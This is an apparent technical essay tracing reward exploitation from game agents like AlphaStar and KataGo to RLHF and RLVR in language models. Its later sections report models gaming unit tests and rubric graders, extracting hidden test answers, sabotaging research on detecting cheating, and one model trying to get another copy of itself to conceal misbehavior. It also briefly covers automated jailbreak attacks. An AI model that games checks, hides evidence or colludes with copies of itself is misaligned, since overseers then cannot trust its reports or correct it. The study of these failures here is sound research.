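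AlphaStar also casts doubt on Yue's explanation. It too had a huge number of possible actions and started from a human policy, yet it improved greatly. The difference between AlphaStar and language models more likely lies in the supply of unsolved problems. A mathematics dataset is fixed, so most of the RL training is soon on problems that the model can already solve. In AlphaStar's league, the opponents improved along with the agent, and the main agents played more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Chen's proposal to concentrate training on unsolved problems does something similar for language models.

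The gains in games resemble those from RLVR much more than those from RLHF, because in games and RLVR the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing, such as a won game or a correct answer. RLHF made the model better at pleasing the people who judged it but worse at some tasks that nobody was rewarding. AlphaGo's RL stage is the closest match to the RLVR results so far, with a moderate gain in strength and a narrower choice of moves. AlphaStar shows that RL starting from an imitator can add much more strength when training keeps producing opponents that the agent can't yet beat.

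## Exploitation in games where the reward is the true objective

In StarCraft and Go, the reward was for winning, which was also what the designers wanted. A policy trained in games like these can still go wrong in four ways. It can collect bonus points that designers added to the win signal. It can win through an interface that gives it abilities human players lack. It can learn through self-play to beat only itself. And it can have blind spots that let a much weaker opponent beat it.

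### Shaped rewards

When wins are too rare to learn from, designers often add shaped rewards, which are extra points for things that usually lead to winning, such as gathering resources or reaching a checkpoint. The agent then gets feedback within seconds, but the reward no longer matches the objective exactly. OpenAI Five learned from hand-written shaped rewards.

The best-known failure is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the goal of the video game CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around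 the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

A shaped reward can rule out this kind of loop if the agent loses points when it loses progress. Let Φ(s) measure how far along the course the boat is in state s, and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole trip, the intermediate terms cancel and the bonuses sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so a full circle gives a total bonus of zero. The targets in the lagoon instead added points every time the boat hit them, with no deductions.

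A stand-in reward can still be unsafe when loops are ruled out. Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, when agents can use any randomized policy, two genuinely different rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. For example, suppose winning a race is really worth 10, coming second 5 and crashing 0, while the game's score gives 10, 9 and 0, which ranks the results correctly. A boat that wins 60% of its races and crashes in the rest averages 6 in both true value and score. A boat that always comes second averages 5 in true value and 9 in score, so training on the score would favor it despite its lower true value.

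OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would finish the course, or adding a small amount of human feedback. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes balancing the proxy reward against closeness to a reference behavior. Both ideas resemble the KL penalty, which would strongly discourage circling in a lagoon because human players almost never do it.

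Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, but AlphaStar's training did not, so a slow win was worth as much as a fast one. Its only shaped rewards were bonuses for following human strategies, and it could do without others largely because it started from imitation.

### The interface

A win earns the same reward whether it comes from good planning or from clicking faster than any person can. The AlphaStar that beat two professionals in December 2018 read the game's data directly, so it could see the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while people have to move a camera around. DeepMind reported that it averaged about 280 actions per minute against 390 for MaNa, one of the professionals, and argued that it had won through better decisions rather than speed. Five days after publishing this, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes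 faster than either professional's. These bursts matter more than the average because a few seconds of superhuman control in a battle can decide a game. A prototype that had to use a camera lost an exhibition match to MaNa, although it had trained for only seven days.

For the full system, Vinyals and colleagues imposed tighter limits. They argue that StarCraft was designed with human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the nature of the game. The agent now had to move a camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. The camera made the game harder for an imitation-trained agent, which beat the built-in Elite bot in 87% of games with it and 96% without it. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the other professional AlphaStar had beaten, approved the conditions and said that its control no longer felt superhuman. He was a co-author of the paper,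 so his approval wasn't independent.

Tighter action limits should make an agent weaker, and very tight ones did. But raising the limit above AlphaStar's setting also made it weaker, in the same simplified training runs that Vinyals and colleagues used to measure the value of human data:

| Action limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
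| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

An agent with no limit could have played exactly as the limited agent did, so the drop in performance must come from what it learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have trained more on controlling individual units than on diverse strategies. If so, learning the easier way to win kept the agent from learning the better one, even though the reward was correct. Longer training might have closed the gap.

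AlphaStar could still select groups of units anywhere on the map and target locations outside the camera more accurately than people can. Vinyals and colleagues say it didn't seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to starting from a policy trained on human play.

### The opponent

In plain self-play, an agent can keep beating its previous version without getting stronger. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The next version learns to beat it with paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock.

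One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its past versions with equal probability. In two-player zero-sum games, this converges in theory to a policy that nobody can exploit, but it wastes games on opponents the agent already beats. If an agent always beats 99 of its 100 past opponents and always loses to the other one, it plays that one in only 1% of its games.

AlphaStar's league used a prioritized version. If x is the agent's chance of beating a past opponent, the probability of choosing that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number that sets how strongly training favors hard opponents. In the example, the agent would play all its games against the one opponent it can't beat. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents:

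| Opponents during training | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained by self-play against its current version had an Elo rating almost as high as that of the agent trained with the mixture. But it lost more than half its games against at least one of its earlier versions, because it had forgotten how to beat that version.

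Choosing well among past versions still leaves out strategies that no version has tried. The league therefore also trained exploiters, agents whose job was to find weaknesses. It had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, which were the ones DeepMind later tested against the public. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players, with priority to the hardest. The other 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
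- Main exploiters, which trained to beat the current main agents. A main exploiter's strategy could be useless against everyone else. When it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy as a new opponent.
- League exploiters, which trained against every past player and looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The main agents reached a test Elo of 1,540 when they were the only agents in the league, 1,693 when main exploiters were added, and 1,824 when league exploiters were added as well. Across the same three leagues, a separate measure of how hard the league as a whole was to exploit rose from 6% to 35% to 62%. Nine of the twelve agents in the full league were exploiters, so three-quarters of the computation went to opponents for the main agents.

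Two results suggest that the defense worked. The main exploiters' performance fell as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 test strategies that weren't part of the league. But DeepMind trained all of these opponents itself, so neither result shows how the finished agent would do against an attacker that could study a frozen copy for as long as it needed.

### Blind spots in a superhuman Go program

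Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran that test in Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They used KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play and search, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and is far stronger than any human. They trained an attacker solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The attacker started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones that searched more deeply.

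The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass. The next attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

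| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker needed only 14% as much training compute as KataGo, and human amateurs could beat it.

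This weakness is what game theorists call exploitability, the gap between the best result a player could guarantee and what it gets against the opponent that is worst for it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1 and the players alternate colors, the value of the game, v, is 0. KataGo averages −0.94 against an attacker that wins 97% of their games, so its exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. KataGo averages 0 against a copy of itself whether or not it has this weakness, so self-play scores can't reveal it.

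People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones. Without the attack, the best humans need a head start to win. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, but said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.

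### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

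Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network KataGo uses, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the patch-based design might be the cause. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

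| Defense | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

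All of these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker used a new trick that led KataGo to needlessly give away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, with the network searching 512 positions per move.

The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Defending against one known attack also took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender. But none of the defenses stopped a newly trained attacker. The transformer result makes network design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an opponent identical to the agent may never lead it into the positions it misjudges. They suggest that training against a population of opponents, as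 in AlphaStar's league, might help, but they didn't test this.

### Implications for language models

Like a win in Go, a unit test that exactly captures a programming task leaves no gap between the reward and the goal. But such a reward can't make a policy reliable in situations that its training never covered. KataGo trained on a correct reward for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days and still misjudged a shape that amateurs can easily learn to handle. It had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before the team trained an attacker to look for them.

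Language models are probably harder to defend than Go agents, because a user can type anything, while a Go attacker can only place a stone or pass. Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attacks, whereas a chatbot that refuses more harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones.

Developers can still borrow the idea of exploiters. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model together with an attacker model that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. PAIR and TAP are automated attacks that write readable prompts and adapt to the model they target. PAIR's success rate fell from 45% to 7%, and TAP's fell from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a third attack, GCG, fell from 62% to 25%, slightly worse than the 23% a rival method achieved. These are large improvements, but they were measured against existing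 attack methods and the attacker used in training. A newly trained attacker might still succeed, as one did against the nine-round KataGo defender after it had learned to beat all its earlier attackers.

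## Exploitation of learned rewards and automatic checks in language models

KataGo had a blind spot even though its reward was correct. RLHF adds another way to fail, because a reward model makes mistakes and RL favors whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers had already run into this problem in 2018 with Atari agents trained by imitation before preference learning.

### A frozen reward model in Atari

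Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Each agent first learned to imitate an expert game tester. A reward model then learned from comparisons between clips of the agent's play, each less than two seconds long, and the agent trained to maximize the reward that model predicted. The researchers blacked out the score so that the agent could not read it. In most experiments a program made the comparisons, preferring whichever clip had earned more points in the real game. The researchers could therefore compare the reward model's predictions with the agent's actual scores.

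Normally the agent and the reward model trained together, with up to 6,800 comparisons added over the course of the run. To test the quality of a finished reward model, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from their most successful run in each game and trained a new agent against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the real score collapsed.

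Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When the model kept training alongside the agent, any behavior that the model overrated soon appeared in the clips, the labeler marked it as bad, and the model changed. Even with this continuing feedback, the real score dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

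This remedy needs a labeler who can recognize the trick. The program could always identify it because it had access to the real score. Agents trained on human contractors' labels did worse than those trained on the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. One cause was that the contractors tried to encourage promising behavior by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, and the agent got stuck repeating pointless movements. Ziegler's raters similarly preferred copied summaries, so more labels from them would probably have reinforced the copying.

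### The three-option example with a wrong reward

In the earlier example, the reference policy chose among three options with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the best policy under a KL penalty multiplied each probability by e^(r/λ) and rescaled. Suppose the reward model still scores the options 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model is wrong only about the rare option, where an error is likely because the training data would contain few examples of it.

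| Policy | KL divergence from reference | Modeled reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Best at λ = 5 | 0.007 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Best at λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Best at λ = 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.91 | −0.83 |
| Best with no penalty | 3.0 | 2 | −1 |

The true value peaks at about 0.22, at a λ of about 2.1. When λ is below about 1.2, the policy is worse than the starting policy. The modeled reward keeps rising as λ falls, so a developer who watched only that number would think training was going well.

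No value of λ produces the policy that always picks option 2, which is worth 1, because the penalty limits the policy's response to correct and mistaken rewards alike.

### Measuring overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgments would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

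They optimized in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first and β how quickly exploitation of the proxy eats into the gain. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The RL score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak divergence. The RL formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

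Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In the RL runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α stayed about the same. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the gold score's peak from a divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on exploitation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from RL than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

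Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The team had seen policies write very long answers for this reason in other experiments. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise both follow bell curves, picking answers with higher proxy scores always raises the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rises.

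Policies trained with different KL penalty strengths had the same gold score whenever they had the same divergence, so the penalty did not improve the tradeoff between the two and acted much like stopping training early. The three-option example behaves the same way, because each λ gives a different point on a single curve. The penalty raised the *proxy* score at a given divergence, which made the proxy more misleading, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other RL runs. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

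Their experiments also can't capture cases in which human judges prefer an answer that isn't what they really want, because the gold model is correct by definition. The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share mistakes. Overoptimization against real human preferences could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

### Later work on the curves

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons, with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Exploitation can still occur with these methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the RL formula also describes them, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline in gold score can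 begin before training has completed its first pass through the comparisons.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true quality of answers as a bell curve with standard deviation σ and prove that, with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality satisfies

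$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part is the same square-root limit that applies when the reward is perfect. The M part comes from counting. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so at best the data identify the best answer among those.

Because of the logarithm, more data helps very little. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The divergence budget should therefore also grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

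Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while M explained 57%. But log M explained 99.0%, so the experiments are stronger evidence for steeply falling returns than for the exact formula. They optimized by picking or reweighting sampled answers and did not train a policy with RL.

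Other researchers use *reference resets*, in which the trainer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In theory, if every round of training reaches its best policy, four rounds at λ = 1 give the same result as one round at λ = 0.25, since each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/λ) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in practice resets did better than gradually weakening the penalty. It attributes this to each reset holding the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved accurate. Resets offer no such protection where the reward model is wrong. In the three-option example, four perfectly optimized rounds at λ = 1 would end at a true value of −0.83.

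### Rare, enormous reward errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is tiny. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, meaning one whose extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy has a 1/t² chance of getting a reward above t, for large t. Another policy raises this chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves the same, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward. Its divergence from the reference is about 0.08 at t = 1,000 but only about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000, where it needs an extreme answer only once in 100,000 attempts. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.00015 could add at most 0.017 to the average reward.

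If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, this policy is no better than the reference, because nearly all its answers are the same as the reference's. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. RL may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training unfolds. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that scores were close to normally distributed in most tests. When they searched for unusually high-scoring text, the best result was so improbable under the reference model that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

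A bounded reward removes the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in most RLVR, a policy at a divergence of 0.02 can gain at most 0.1 in reward. But a bounded reward can still be wrong, as in the three-option example, where rewards never exceed 2 and the policy ends up choosing the harmful option nine times out of ten. The proof that light tails are safe also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice.

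### A reference policy that is only an imitation

The penalty keeps a policy close to a model of human behavior, which differs from actual human behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference becomes dangerous as agents grow more capable.

Suppose people would never take some action in a situation, but an imitation model that wasn't trained on that situation gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes the action has an infinite KL divergence from people's behavior but only 6.9 nats from the model's. More careful prediction doesn't prevent this. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful prediction leaves some probability for actions that the training data don't rule out, and RL can then make those actions common.

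Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the human data. When something unprecedented happens, a policy can switch to earning nearly maximal reward while diverging from the imitator by an amount that depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the reward and the event. More human data hardly helps, because the amount of divergence that is safe to allow grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

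One experiment tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student in a conversation. RL trained the teacher to elicit replies from the student that sounded positive. The base model was also the reference policy, and the experiment capped the total divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent teacher tends to get a silent student. The teacher used much of its allowed divergence from the base model on the first few silences. Later silences added little divergence, because the base model itself predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also learned to drop blank lines so that more empty turns would fit. A separate language model preferred the base model's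 conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of silence, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from the reference model of it. They also found that silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence rather than the average per token. By that standard, the 66 nats that a long TMax episode could accumulate at 0.001 nats per token would be a large budget.

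The experiment is small, and the proof concerns an imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues say that the silent policy confirms only part of their theory. They don't think another measure of distance would be better, because capping the total difference in probabilities would be worse even with a perfect copy of human behavior. As a fix, they propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the human data gives it, and asks a person for help when these probabilities add up to too little. If the plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator, and tying an agent to it would limit how far the agent could surpass people.

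AlphaStar's reference policy was also trained to imitate human players, so it must have given some probability to actions that no player would take. This mattered less in StarCraft than in language models, because a strange strategy that won was still a success.

### Automatic checks that cover part of the goal

The automatic checks in RLVR resemble a win at Go more than a reward model's scores do. But winning is the whole aim of Go, whereas unit tests cover only some of what a programmer wants. If three tests check a sorting function, a program that stores the three expected answers gets the full reward but can't sort any other list.

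*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measures how often tests accept wrong solutions. Of 873 attempts from the data used to train one open coding model, 19.4% passed their tests although the submitted code behaved differently from the correct fix on a case mentioned in the task description. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but RL would still reward them. In benchmarks, with one attempt per task, cheating succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 and on 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Repairing the tests is also hard to automate, since 61.9% of the extra tests that language models wrote rejected the correct solution.

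Many tasks have no tests, so developers ask another language model to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such a grader has the same weaknesses as a learned reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two graders on medical and science questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger one on 92%. Training against the weaker grader sharply raised the scores it gave, while the panel's scores soon leveled off, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found. Using the stronger grader reduced the exploitation but did not end it. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, an agent in RL training learned to put increasingly complicated code into its outputs, which led the judge model to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

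Developers now protect graders from cheating in several ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the tests in a separate environment, removing the history that could reveal the correct solution, and using a model to inspect passing code for cheating. Code the model judged to be a successful cheat received no reward. The benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) keeps the agent's code from reading the expected answers or writing to the reward file, and gives no reward if the tests fail to run. Its developers also tested their own graders with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work, much as AlphaStar's exploiters searched for weaknesses in the main agents.

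### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program early so that it reports success, and trained it with RL on tasks from Anthropic's real training that were open to these tricks. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research on detecting cheating. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but much of the misbehavior remained on agentic tasks.

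One simple remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other bad behavior did not appear. The researchers think that pretraining had already linked cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so a model that learned to cheat against instructions picked up the others too. They chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the tricks, so the study provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a model that learns to exploit a test can also start behaving badly in other ways.

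Cheating also makes models harder to evaluate. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies.

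| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable. The evaluation doesn't show that RL caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate of cheating.

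Greater capability can increase exploitation of a reward, reduce it, or leave it about the same. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that in some environments more capable agents suddenly began to exploit a wrong reward, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited its reward model about as much as a smaller one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that when models were rewarded for claiming that a statement is provable, whether or not it is, those better at producing answers a program could verify bluffed less. RL can reinforce an honest solution only if the model can produce one, and coding agents often exploit the tests when their task is impossible.

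### Where the experience with games fell short

Language models later exploited rewards that covered only part of a goal, much as the boat in CoastRunners did when it circled for points. The Atari experiments with frozen reward models anticipated the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, as well as a standard way to limit it, which is to keep collecting new judgments as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score.

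Research on game agents gave much less warning about attacks on the grader itself. Some game agents had exploited errors in a simulator, but AlphaStar could act only through the game and had no way to edit the record of who won. A coding agent, by contrast, may work on the same computer that runs its tests. The Atari agents had to find each loophole by trial and error, whereas a language model has already read about test suites, hidden answers and ways around them, and can look for a loophole in a task it has never seen.

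A loophole in a game was also easy to notice, since anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly too. METR found this somewhat reassuring, partly because OpenAI had avoided training on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. But OpenAI also reported to METR that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR warns that a future model that shows much less cheating may have learned to avoid detection.

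## Loss of variety and of human style

Even with an accurate reward and no cheating, RL can change a policy in two ways that don't show up in its score. The policy can lose variety, using fewer distinct strategies or giving fewer distinct answers. It can also lose human style, so that it no longer behaves as people do. Either loss can happen without the other. A Go program that always played the most common human opening would look human in any single game but would have no variety. A program that picked legal moves at random would vary its play more than any person does, but its moves would not look human.

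### Measuring the two losses

When a researcher can list the options, entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over them:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y),\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H(\pi)}$$

N_eff is the effective number of options. It equals 3 for a policy that picks each of three options equally often and 1 for a policy that always picks the same one.

Variety is harder to measure in text because two answers can express the same idea in different words. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, had each model write 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then counted the distinct short word sequences in the answers, correcting for length. They also turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were. As a third measure, they used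 a language-inference model to judge how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied one another. They ran the same measures on answers to different prompts to detect a model that writes in one style whatever the prompt.

Variety in single words can also differ from variety in whole answers. A model could assign similar probabilities to many next words at every step and still tell the same joke each time. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures the two separately and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect them differently.

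Researchers usually measure human style in games by how accurately an agent predicts human moves. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested their imitation-trained agent DipNet this way in *No Press Diplomacy*. It matched 61.3% of people's orders to single units when the test supplied the person's earlier orders for that turn, and 47.5% when it had to build on its own earlier orders. It matched a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. The same network scored differently on each measure, so accuracy figures from two projects are comparable only if they use the same measure and test conditions.

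Accuracy also doesn't measure lost variety. Suppose 60% of players make move A in some position and 40% make move B. A policy that always plays A predicts 60% of the moves, the highest accuracy possible, even though it never plays B. The average log-probability that the policy gives to people's actual moves would show the loss, because it is negative infinity if the policy gives B zero probability.

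### Why maximizing reward narrows a policy

Expected reward is a weighted average, so it rises whenever probability moves from a lower-scoring option to a higher-scoring one, however small the gap. If people prefer answer A to answer B 52% of the time, a reward model like InstructGPT's would score A about 0.08 higher. A policy that started with an even split and trained without a KL penalty would maximize its reward by always answering A, even though people prefer B 48% of the time. With a KL penalty weighted by λ = 0.05, the best policy would still choose A 83% of the time.

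The penalty is a weak defense because, in its usual direction, it is small even when a policy drops most of its behavior. If the reference policy spreads evenly over 16 answers, a policy that drops 15 of them has a KL divergence of log 16, or 2.8 nats, which at λ = 0.05 takes only 0.14 off the reward. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues whose title describes RL with a KL penalty as "Designed to Mode Collapse". Mode collapse is the common term for a model falling back on a few kinds of output.

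RL can increase variety at first and reduce it later. In the earlier three-option example, the reference policy has an effective number of options of 2.1. The best policy at λ = 1 has 2.9, because it raises the probability of good options that the reference rarely chose. At λ = 0.25, the best policy has 1.4.

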